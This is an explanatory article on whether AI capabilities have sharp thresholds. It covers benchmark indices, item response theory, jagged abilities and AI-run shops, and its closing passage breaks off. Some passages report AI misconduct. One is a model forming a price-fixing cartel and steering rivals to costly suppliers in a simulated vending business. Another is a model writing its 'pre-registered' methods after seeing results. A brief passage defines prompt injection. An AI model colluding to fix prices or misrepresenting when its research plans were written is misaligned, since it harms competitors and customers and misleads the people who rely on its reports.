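# Is there a sharp boundary between what AI can and cannot do? Capability thresholds in arguments about AI risk

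## What it means to say that AI can do one task and not another

In artificial intelligence (AI), a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a new task becomes feasible or a rule begins to require a safeguard. Many arguments about AI risk refer to such thresholds. Some depend on the stronger single-line assumption that one sharp and stable boundary separates the tasks AI can do from those it cannot. This assumption matters most in the dispute over whether people could get powerful tools from AI, such as software, proofs and designs, before AI systems could pursue a goal through obstacles and human opposition. Any answer depends on what "can" means, and people use the word loosely.

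### A good programmer and a poor shopkeeper

As a rough summary, AI systems in 2026 could write excellent software, but nobody would trust them to run a small business. Coding agents (AI systems that act through software tools instead of only answering questions) write code on their own for hours, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs of how well AI models manage a simulated vending business. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real boutique, Andon Market, and put an agent called Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000 and an instruction to turn a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a family of models that many programmers use daily. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna planned the store, stocked it and hired two people, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

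Five months later a reporter for SFGate, whose account appears at length in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), walked in on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. Of the $100,000, $60,000 remained. IEEE Spectrum found that Luna kept noticing a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the floor, taking it for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to pick it up. (The clerk called Luna a "decent manager" all the same.)

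In the sentence about the programmer-shopkeeper, "can" sets a lower standard for programming than for running a business. In the first half, it means that the system usually returns working code when a person gives it a programming job. If the code doesn't work, the person notices and asks again. In the second half, "can" means that the system will keep a business healthy for months without anyone correcting it.

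An AI that can't be trusted to run a shop may be incompetent or dishonest. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal let Claude run a vending kiosk in its offices, starting with $1,000. Claude bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Early in 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it also organised a price-fixing cartel and steered competitors towards expensive suppliers in a version of the simulation with rival machines. The newer model was better at running a shop, but this conduct is a reason not to trust it unsupervised.

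By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged about $15,500 from the same $500. The simulation may be too easy, but Luna's losses are weak evidence of that, because Luna began on an older model and a boutique can go wrong in more ways than a vending machine. Many new shops run by people also lose money in their first five months. Luna forecast a profit within three months. Its owners thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and planned to switch to better models as they appeared. Andon Labs also handed a café in Stockholm to another agent, Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported strong early business. No one can check the claim that "AI cannot run a small business" until it specifies the system, the business, the measure of success and how much help humans give.

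### Tasks, capabilities and goals

A task is a piece of work with a condition for success, such as writing a program that passes twenty given tests. Running a shop well is a task in this sense only once somebody decides whether "well" means a profit after a year, contented staff or both.

A capability is what a system can do at a stated success rate, under stated conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a similar formal definition: a model has a capability if its average score, over a range of questions and prompts, stays clearly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. Averaging keeps a lucky answer from counting as a capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a program that picks each fragment of text at random. It has some chance of producing any given text, including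 a correct proof, but it has almost no interesting capabilities.

Reliability is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, and how much of it a capability requires depends on the use. A payroll system that pays 95% of staff correctly is not reliable enough. A model that breaks into a bank's network once in fifty attempts is unreliable by office standards, but it can still harm the bank. High reliability on a test can also mislead people about what the test-taker can do. A person who has memorised the labels on every vase in a test will sort the genuine antiques from the forgeries perfectly, but will not be able to judge a new vase.

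Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, software and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. According to Harding and Sharadin, most practitioners hold that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under at least one set of conditions. (They think this too generous, because of cases like the memorised vases.) On that view, a good result under one set of conditions is enough to show that the model can do the task, while a bad result shows only that those conditions did not work, since a different prompt might have done better. *The Master Key Hypothesis* accordingly separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. It is therefore much harder to support the claim that AI cannot do a task than the claim that it can, and risk arguments that draw a line between what AI can and cannot do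 need both kinds of claim.

The disputed tasks are of two kinds, tool building and robust goal pursuit. Tool building means producing things that others can use, such as code, proofs, designs or plans. Robust goal pursuit means continuing to work toward an outcome through obstacles, changed conditions and opposition, without outside correction. Fixing a bug on request is tool building. Keeping a shop solvent while suppliers cheat, staff arrive late and the landlord raises the rent is closer to robust goal pursuit, though it is a milder test if the owners help. For example, Andon Labs staff helped the AI manager Luna with the lease and permits. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that when Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

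One heading describes a product and the other a way of working, so a single job can fall under both. For example, a month-long programming project that keeps breaking might require a lot of persistence. How far this undermines the idea of tools without goals is a separate dispute.

Goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome, differs from the ability to bring the outcome about. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turn the difference into a measurement. They ask how far a model uses the capabilities it has toward a goal someone has given it:

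GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result on the task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the best result the model could achieve with full use of its skills. The researchers estimate R* by testing each skill separately. One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them any number of times with an unreliable ruler. Choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17 centimetres but stops measuring early and gets 16. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. A less skilled model that gets 16 centimetres scores 1 if 16 is the best it could achieve.

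Most of the eight models in the study, all now old, scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. The towers are a toy problem, and the formula works only where researchers can break a task into skills and test each one separately. Nobody has done this for running a shop, so Luna's poor results don't show whether the agent lacked the skill or failed to apply it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about behavioural tests in general, that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than an absence of goal-directed behaviour.

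### Two meanings of "threshold"

Discussions of AI often confuse the threshold at which a system becomes able to do a task with the threshold at which it is allowed to do it. The distinction is easy to see with driving. A fifteen-year-old may be able to drive a car, but in most countries the law makes them wait.

A threshold can mean the point at which a task becomes feasible, so that models below it fail to find a serious flaw in a bank's software and models above it succeed. If such a point exists, people find it by testing. A threshold can also mean a level at which a rule takes effect. For example, a company might promise to tighten its security once a model passes a certain test of hacking skill. People choose these levels, and they can choose an exact number even where ability rises smoothly past it, just as people reach the legal driving age on a birthday although their driving doesn't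 improve overnight. A company's published threshold is therefore not evidence of a jump in what its models can do.

### Three claims inside one line

The single-line assumption concerns thresholds of feasibility, and it bundles together three claims. Each can fail while the other two hold.

1. *All tasks fall in one order of difficulty.* Languages break this claim. One person reads Polish and no Greek, another reads Greek and no Polish. Each reads nearly everything in one language and nothing in the other, in whatever room they sit the test. But no ranking of the pages from easy to hard fits both readers.
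2. *Success drops steeply at one point in that order.* Golf breaks this one. Longer putts are harder for everybody, and a given player's results on a given green are fairly steady from one week to the next. Yet a professional who almost never misses from two feet holes only about half of putts from eight feet, and the success rate goes on sliding from there. There is no distance at which the player stops being able to putt.
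3. *The point does not depend on how someone tests the system.* Here a high shelf will do. Shelves come in a single order, and a person's success stops abruptly at the height of their fingertips. Then somebody brings a step stool.

A standard formula from the theory of testing, the two-parameter logistic model, makes the claims more exact. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats it as the usual model of capability. It gives the chance of success as

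P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the system, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how abruptly success falls as difficulty rises. If tasks fall in one order, a single θ for each system and a single b for each task will predict the results. If the drop is steep, a is large: success falls from 90% to 10% over a stretch of difficulty equal to about 4.4 divided by a, so a tenfold increase in a makes the doubtful zone ten times narrower. If the boundary stays put, θ does not move when testers change the prompt, add tools or pay for more computing time.

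The same work also describes a limit of this picture. In its formula, more ability never hurts, but too much of a propensity (what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do) may. For example, some appetite for risk helps a shopkeeper, but too much ruins the shop. A line through a ranking of tasks captures ability but leaves out propensity, although "cannot be trusted" often refers to propensity.

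Such a line matters in arguments about AI risk because, if tool building lies below it and robust goal pursuit above it, people could use powerful AI before AI could threaten them. They might use that interval to build defences or work out how to make later systems safe. The argument relies on all three claims: a single order makes it meaningful to place tool building below goal pursuit, a steep drop separates the two, and a fixed boundary means a better prompt cannot close the gap. Anyone who thinks the most useful tools require robust goal pursuit will deny that the interval exists.

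### Why "human level" is a poor marker

The most familiar threshold is human level, but it is a poor marker because AI systems do not gain skills in the same order as people or at matching strengths. Their abilities are jagged, meaning that they are strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find about equally hard. A system may surpass people at one skill years before it matches them at another. No single date therefore counts as reaching human level, unless it is the date when the system's worst skill catches up with people's, and by then its best skills will be far beyond anyone's.

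*If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that "human-level AI" has no agreed test and may arrive after the developments that deserve attention. According to the post, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers will certainly arrive after those developments. This is because an AI system does not need every human skill to do damage. A system that can break into computer networks can be dangerous even if it struggles with staff rosters. Similarly, chess programs did not need a grandmaster's intuition to beat grandmasters, because they could search millions of positions instead.

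Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, launched the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* that, at the launch, Bengio called the idea of AI reaching human levels "meaningless" now, because future systems will be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands". The safety report describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

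"Human level" is an acceptable shorthand for a distant, hypothetical machine, but it becomes less useful as real systems get closer, because the question is then which skills they have and what those skills allow. The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes using the point at which AI becomes superhuman at strategy instead. Strategic ability has an obvious bearing on who ends up in control. But strategy may itself be a bundle of skills (planning, persuasion, predicting what opponents will do) that arrive at different times, in which case this threshold has the same problem as "human level".

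## Whether all tasks can be ranked on one scale of difficulty

Drawing a line between what AI can and cannot do requires ranking tasks by difficulty. The strictest such ranking is the Guttman scale, which the sociologist Louis Guttman described in the 1940s. On a Guttman scale, anyone who can solve a task can also solve every easier one. School arithmetic comes close because a pupil who can do long division can almost always multiply, and one who can multiply can almost always add.

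Three tasks allow eight patterns of success and failure, but a Guttman scale permits only four: none solved, the easiest one, the easiest two, or all three. With ten tasks, it permits 11 of 1,024 patterns. If the tasks people give to AI formed such a scale, we could tell exactly which tasks a system solved from how many it solved. But a single system that solves a hard task and fails an easier one breaks the scale, and AI systems, like people, sometimes get easy questions wrong and guess right on hard ones. The strict claim is therefore false, and the interesting version is about how likely a system is to solve each task.

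### Difficulty as a matter of odds

Item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams, supplies that version. Its standard formula is the two-parameter logistic model, here with words for ability and difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty share the same units, so we can subtract one from the other. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. When ability equals difficulty, that power is zero, exp gives 1, and the chance of success is one half. A task's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a system has an even chance of solving it. The slope, a, is how steeply the chance of success drops as tasks get harder.

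Suppose a system has an ability of 2 and faces three tasks.

| Slope | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| a = 5 | 99% | 50% | 1% |

Only the lower row resembles a sharp boundary. In the upper row, the system fails the easiest task about a quarter of the time and solves the hardest about as often. If the three attempts are independent, about 27% of runs through the tasks will break the Guttman pattern, for example when the system fails the easiest task but solves the middle one. With a slope of 5, fewer than 1% will. As the slope increases without limit, the formula approaches a Guttman scale.

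But the tasks are in the same order in both rows, so evidence that AI performance fits one scale is not by itself evidence of a boundary.

### One number for a whole model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies this formula to AI models in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

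Models are hard to compare because few of them take the same tests. A benchmark that challenges one generation of models is trivial for the next, so developers stop using it. But if some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Ho and colleagues did this with item response theory, treating each benchmark as a single question. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the possible pairings. A program then adjusted each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

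The formula fit the scores well. On average, it accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The rankings also matched common experience, with GPT-5 above o3 and both well above GPT-4. Some of this fit is to be expected, because the program used the same scores to set about 250 abilities, difficulties and slopes. But one number per model could not have fit the scores nearly so well if abilities in maths, coding and general knowledge were largely unrelated.

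Ho and colleagues say that a single number "of course" does not describe a model fully, and that they chose it for simplicity. Their prediction errors also have a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

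The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, as listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to them. It compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

The scale's units are arbitrary, because doubling every slope while halving every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. A slope of 5 is therefore steep only in relation to how far apart the tasks and systems lie. Epoch AI treats a gain of 10 points as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, at least in theory. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disagrees, arguing that the spacing comes from modelling assumptions and that going from an IQ of 85 to 100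 is not really the same gain as going from 115 to 130. The spacing doesn't affect how tasks are ranked, but it can affect whether a gain on the index looks like a sudden jump.

Even if each model's ability is a single number, the order of difficulty can differ between models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with an index of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an index of 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore harder than WeirdML for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one. The mix of questions may partly explain this, because a benchmark with both easy and hard questions will have a shallow slope. Individual questions might keep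 the same order of difficulty across models even when whole benchmarks do not.

### General capability and a remainder

Another way to look for a common factor is principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. It then finds another weighted sum, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports such an analysis for benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. Many scores were missing, so the analysis estimated each of them from five similar models. (This probably strengthens the common pattern a little, since the estimates copy whatever similar models share.)

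The largest component captured about half the variance. Every benchmark's weight on it had the same sign and a similar size, so it is roughly an average of all the tests. The next component was borderline significant when compared with random data of the same shape, and the rest looked like noise.

Models scored high on the borderline component if they did well at simulated office work, at operating a computer and at the factory-building game Factorio. They scored low if they did well at understanding video, at visual physics puzzles and at the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems. The analyst who found the component was puzzled by it until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

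The remaining component complicates the dispute over tools and goals. Proofs are a clear case of tool building. Office work and computer use over many steps are the closest thing in these data to persistent work toward an outcome, although they are far from pursuing a goal against opposition. If the component is real, then among models of equal general capability, those better at long tasks tended to be worse at advanced maths. The effect is small and comes from a small set of mostly older models, so it would be a mistake to draw strong conclusions from it.

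Developers can also change the gap between a model's ability in one field and its general ability. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths and software on the same scale as its general index. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at maths as expected of a model with a general index of 160. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's lead in software had lasted through most generations, while its maths deficit may be shrinking. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the maths index was within one point of the general index.

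### Why scores that rise together may have separate causes

The common factor does describe benchmark scores, but it is weak evidence that a single ability drives them all, because nearly all scores rise with time and computing power. It therefore gives little reason to conclude that a system good enough at proofs must soon be good at everything else.

Two traits can be strongly correlated without sharing a mechanism. Between the ages of three and twelve, for example, taller children tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Among children who are all exactly seven, the correlation mostly disappears.

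The same can happen with AI. Suppose a model's skill at proofs is the sum of a general gain, which comes with later release dates and more computing power, and a separate amount that depends on how its developer trained it for proofs. Suppose its skill at long tasks is the same general gain plus its own separate amount. Let the general gain vary between models with a standard deviation of 2 and each separate amount with a standard deviation of 1, all unrelated to each other. Variances are the squares of these numbers, so the correlation between the two skills is

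4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

Among models with the same date and computing power, the correlation between the two skills is zero. A developer who improved one skill through better training would not improve the other.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank models in exactly the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Pairs from different fields, such as maths and coding, were correlated nearly as strongly as pairs from the same field. But Epoch AI warns that the correlation depends heavily on the range of models included. One of its data sets runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. By contrast, the benchmark Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that different tests could rank some of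 them differently.

Comparing only models of the same age and size would help, but that test is also imperfect. If one real ability underlies both skills and grows with computing power, holding computing power fixed removes most of the differences in that ability too. The correlation would fall even though the skills share a mechanism. Better evidence would come from training a model on one kind of task and checking whether it improves at another.

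Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In a deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In a contingent world, developers have to work on each skill separately. They do so because customers want all the skills, so benchmark scores look roughly the same as in a deep world. Early large language models are a precedent for the deep world, because they learned to predict text and overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. AlphaGo, which played Go better than any person and could do nothing else, is a precedent for the contingent one.

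Claude's profile is some evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding did not automatically produce exceptional maths ability. Developers' spending on specialised training data is also some evidence, although they might spend this money even if skills transferred well between tasks. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training, to see whether the scores follow general capability, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

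Epoch AI scales its separate indices for maths and software to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so they can't show whether maths as a whole is improving faster than software. They can still show that a family of models has moved from behind to ahead in maths.

### How much a correlation of 0.8 leaves open

Set the causes aside and suppose that two abilities really do have a stable correlation of 0.8 across models. Somebody measures one of them and wants to predict the other. The uncertainty that remains, as a share of the original standard deviation, is

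√(1 − 0.8²) = √0.36 = 0.6

So 60% of the original spread remains. Suppose each ability is scored like IQ, with a bell-shaped distribution, an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A model that scores 130 on proofs should score about 124 on long tasks, with a standard deviation of 9 around that estimate. About one such model in six will score below 115. With Epoch AI's median of 0.73 in place of 0.8, about 68% of the spread remains.

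The common factor predicts a model's average score across many tasks much better than its score on a single task. Suppose 36 tasks each have a correlation of 0.8 with a general index, and the variation the index doesn't explain on each task is unrelated to that on the others. This unexplained variation has a spread of 0.6 standard deviations for a single task, but only 0.1 (0.6 divided by the square root of 36) for the average of all 36, because a model's unexpected strengths and weaknesses mostly cancel out. The index can therefore predict overall benchmark performance well but still be a poor guide to whether a model that writes excellent proofs can also keep a shop solvent.

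Some uses of the index need only the average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats machine intelligence as a continuum and calls the Rosetta Stone method a sound framework for extrapolating AI progress. That seems fair for the general pace of progress. But an argument that people will get powerful tools from AI before dangerous agents depends on which of two particular abilities comes first, and a forecast of the average does not show that.

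### Eighteen scales instead of one

Researchers can measure abilities separately from the start. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for rating how much a question demands on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. GPT-4o used the rules to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, giving each a level from 0 to 5 or above on every scale. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

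The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that don't place a higher demand on any other scale. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

On Zhou and colleagues' scales, a model's ability depends only on its own answers. Earlier factor analyses of language models, by Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Ruan and colleagues, extracted their factors from the scores of a whole population of models. Those models are now old, and the factors depended on which ones were in the sample. According to Zhou and colleagues, the factors that researchers found changed within a few months as new models appeared.

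The resulting profiles crossed, so no single ranking of the models is right for every task. Larger models did better on knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, at identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, at modelling other minds. Some of these gains appeared even in a small model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

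Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to train a predictor of which questions a model would get right. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictor could tell which was which about 84% of the time on average, and 75% of the time on benchmarks it had never seen. A model's average score does no better than chance on this test, because it gives every question the same probability of success. The study mainly compared the predictor with average scores and with predictors that used the text of the question, so these comparisons don't show how well a single overall rating of difficulty would have done. Six of the scales did about as well as all 18, which suggests that the useful number is much smaller.

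If difficulty is measured on several scales, one task is harder than another for every system only if it demands at least as much on every scale. Many pairs of tasks meet this condition. For example, a long proof with three difficult steps is harder than the same proof with one. But some pairs can't be ranked this way. Zhou and colleagues mention the "Sally-Anne" puzzle, in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. This puzzle may demand level 4 in modelling other minds and nothing in quantitative reasoning. A question about which conclusions follow from four statements about groups A to E may demand level 4 in logic and nothing in modelling other minds, so neither task is harder for every system. Demands often rise together in existing benchmarks, but even when two demands have a correlation of 0.8, some tasks can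 be high on one and at zero on the other.

Tool building and robust goal pursuit probably can't be ranked on one scale. A research-level proof demands far more mathematics than running a shop for a year, but less judgement about suppliers, staff and customers. Some tool-building jobs may demand no more than the shop does on any scale, and every system would manage those first. Whether building the most powerful tools is one of these jobs depends on what it demands, which a high general score doesn't show. The 18 scales don't show it yet either, because Zhou and colleagues had only about 300 questions that tested the modelling of other minds, and few that required a model to interact with a changing situation.

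## Why AI ability is uneven across kinds of task

The term "jagged" for AI's uneven abilities comes from a 2023 paper on an experiment with management consultants, which described the limit of what AI could do as a "jagged technological frontier".

### The consultants' experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026, journal version) describes an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. One of the researchers was Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies AI at work. Everyone first did a task without AI, to give a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short set of videos and documents on how to use it.

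About half of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps that included brainstorming, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked about 25% faster. Graders who marked the work out of 10 gave an average of 4.4 to people without AI, 5.7 to those with GPT-4 and 5.9 to those who also had the training materials, a gain of about 32% for the two AI groups together. (Press coverage of the 2023 working paper, such as VentureBeat's *Enterprise workers gain 40 percent performance boost from GPT-4, Harvard study finds*, gave the gain as 40%.)

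The other half had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential to grow. A spreadsheet suggested an answer, but details in notes from interviews with company insiders changed it. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time, and those who also had the training materials only 60%. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and consultants trusted it. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI-assisted advice clearer and more persuasive, even when it was wrong.

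The experiment doesn't show how common such failures were, because the researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong and tested both assignments several times beforehand. It also measured people working with AI rather than AI alone. But the two assignments were meant to be about equally complex for a consultant, so even one failure shows that GPT-4's limits did not match the consultants' sense of difficulty. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, and one from 2026 might well find the clue.

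Jaggedness is therefore a mismatch between how tasks rank in difficulty for people and how they rank for machines. A pocket calculator is extremely jagged, since it multiplies twelve-digit numbers instantly but cannot read a bus timetable. This doesn't confuse people, because they know what calculators are for. Language models, by contrast, attempt almost any task, and they can fail at one that is very similar to another they do well. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users who get a correct answer to one question and a confident, wrong answer to another that looks nearly the same.

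### Where the unevenness comes from

One traditional explanation is that evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed to do, such as recognising faces and guessing what others intend, so those skills should be hardest for machines. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, objects that AI has steadily matched or passed people at facial recognition, producing language and social understanding. He suggests that AI might reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries from the physics known in 1904 and still be worse than the best human at selling business software.

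Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives four more specific causes. Her talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, opens with the example of models that could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

AI ability is uneven partly because some tasks are easier to check than others. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, each attempt is marked, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Maths and coding have improved so fast because proof checkers and software tests can mark huge numbers of attempts automatically. A business strategy is harder to mark because it may take years to succeed or fail, and luck may decide the result. Toner gives the example of planning a child's summer around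 camps of different lengths, their reviews and which friends are going. This isn't intellectually taxing, but it is difficult to mark automatically.

Cheap checking also helps after training. Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in one attempt out of 100, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one valid proof in 300 attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

and a proof checker will find it. A model that produces one good business strategy in 100 would leave its user with 300 plans, about three of them good, and no quick way to tell which. Coey draws the general lesson that a model's best performance matters most where one success is enough, and its worst where one failure could be catastrophic.

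A model can use only what it learned in training and the context it is given. Software is ideal in this respect because a program is already text that a user can paste into the model's input. By contrast, a colleague of Toner's manages their Georgetown research centre's finances through awkward university websites. Some of the guidance is out of date, and the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to phone or email them. However well a model reasoned, it would struggle with this job without that information. Collecting it for Georgetown would probably not help much at another university.

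AI is less reliable when people are trying to make it fail. This is not a concern for a scientist who uses AI to analyse data, but it is for a company whose AI agent answers emails from the public. An agent that mishandles one message in 10,000 is very reliable with ordinary customers, but a fraudster who discovers that message can send it every day. One type of attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and the model follows them when it reads the text. Average scores are a poor guide to how a system will perform against people who are looking for its worst case.

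**Physical work.** Robots can already mix some powders and liquids and measure the results, which is useful in certain kinds of materials research. They are much less suited to the work of Toner's husband, a chemist, who builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work and builds another. Even advice given over a video call may depend on decades of handling equipment. This gap may be narrowing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to the company, as relayed by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the model beat other leading models and most systems built specifically to control robots on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. But a simulation is much tidier than a chemist's bench.

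Mollick adds a fifth cause, the lack of lasting memory. In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he explains that language models do not permanently learn from new tasks. A shop manager knows after six months which supplier delivers late, but a model starts each job with the same knowledge unless someone saves notes for it, and it must reread those notes each time. Developers are working on the problem, but it persists. According to Zvi, Andon Labs found that Fable 5.2 struggled with memory when it ran a simulated vending business.

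These causes mostly favour tool building over robust goal pursuit. Code and proofs are text, they are easy to check, and usually nobody is trying to sabotage them. Keeping a business alive against competitors has almost none of these advantages. This gives some support to the view that powerful tools will come first, but the causes do not separate the two kinds of task cleanly. Breaking into a computer network means defeating an opponent, yet the attacker can see whether each step worked and works almost entirely with text. Developing a new drug is tool building, but it takes laboratories, patients and years of work.

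### One expert's trial of a late-2026 model

Mollick used Claude Fable 5.2 before its public release and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in November 2026. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He said the model "almost" qualified, and called it "Jagged AGI". He had used the same label in April 2025 for two much weaker models, o3 and Gemini 2.5, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. He meant then that AI was superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. He considered Fable 5.2 uneven too, but no longer in the form of simple errors and made-up facts.

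Mollick asked an AI model to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to change the colours and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six games, all of which worked on the first try.

Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 for a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and estimated the business's chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA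 students, but he stopped before the launch because he worried that customers would get poor value for their money. The trial is therefore good evidence that the model can plan a business, but it did not test whether the model can run one.

Fable 5.2 wrote an academic paper estimating what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. It chose the question and found the data. When Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, but several later records of business activity showed no comparable rise. No human has fully checked these findings. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked the model to register its hypothesis and methods in advance, but it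 kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

The same habit of adding without cutting caused more trouble in a project to build hundreds of small 3D worlds. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 retells the story from Mollick's post in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026). Teams of AI agents made 328 worlds in two days. Some were poor, and some repeated each other. Three teams, for example, each built a cyclone of animals (reindeer, manta rays and storks). Mollick told the agents to stop making new worlds and polish the existing ones.

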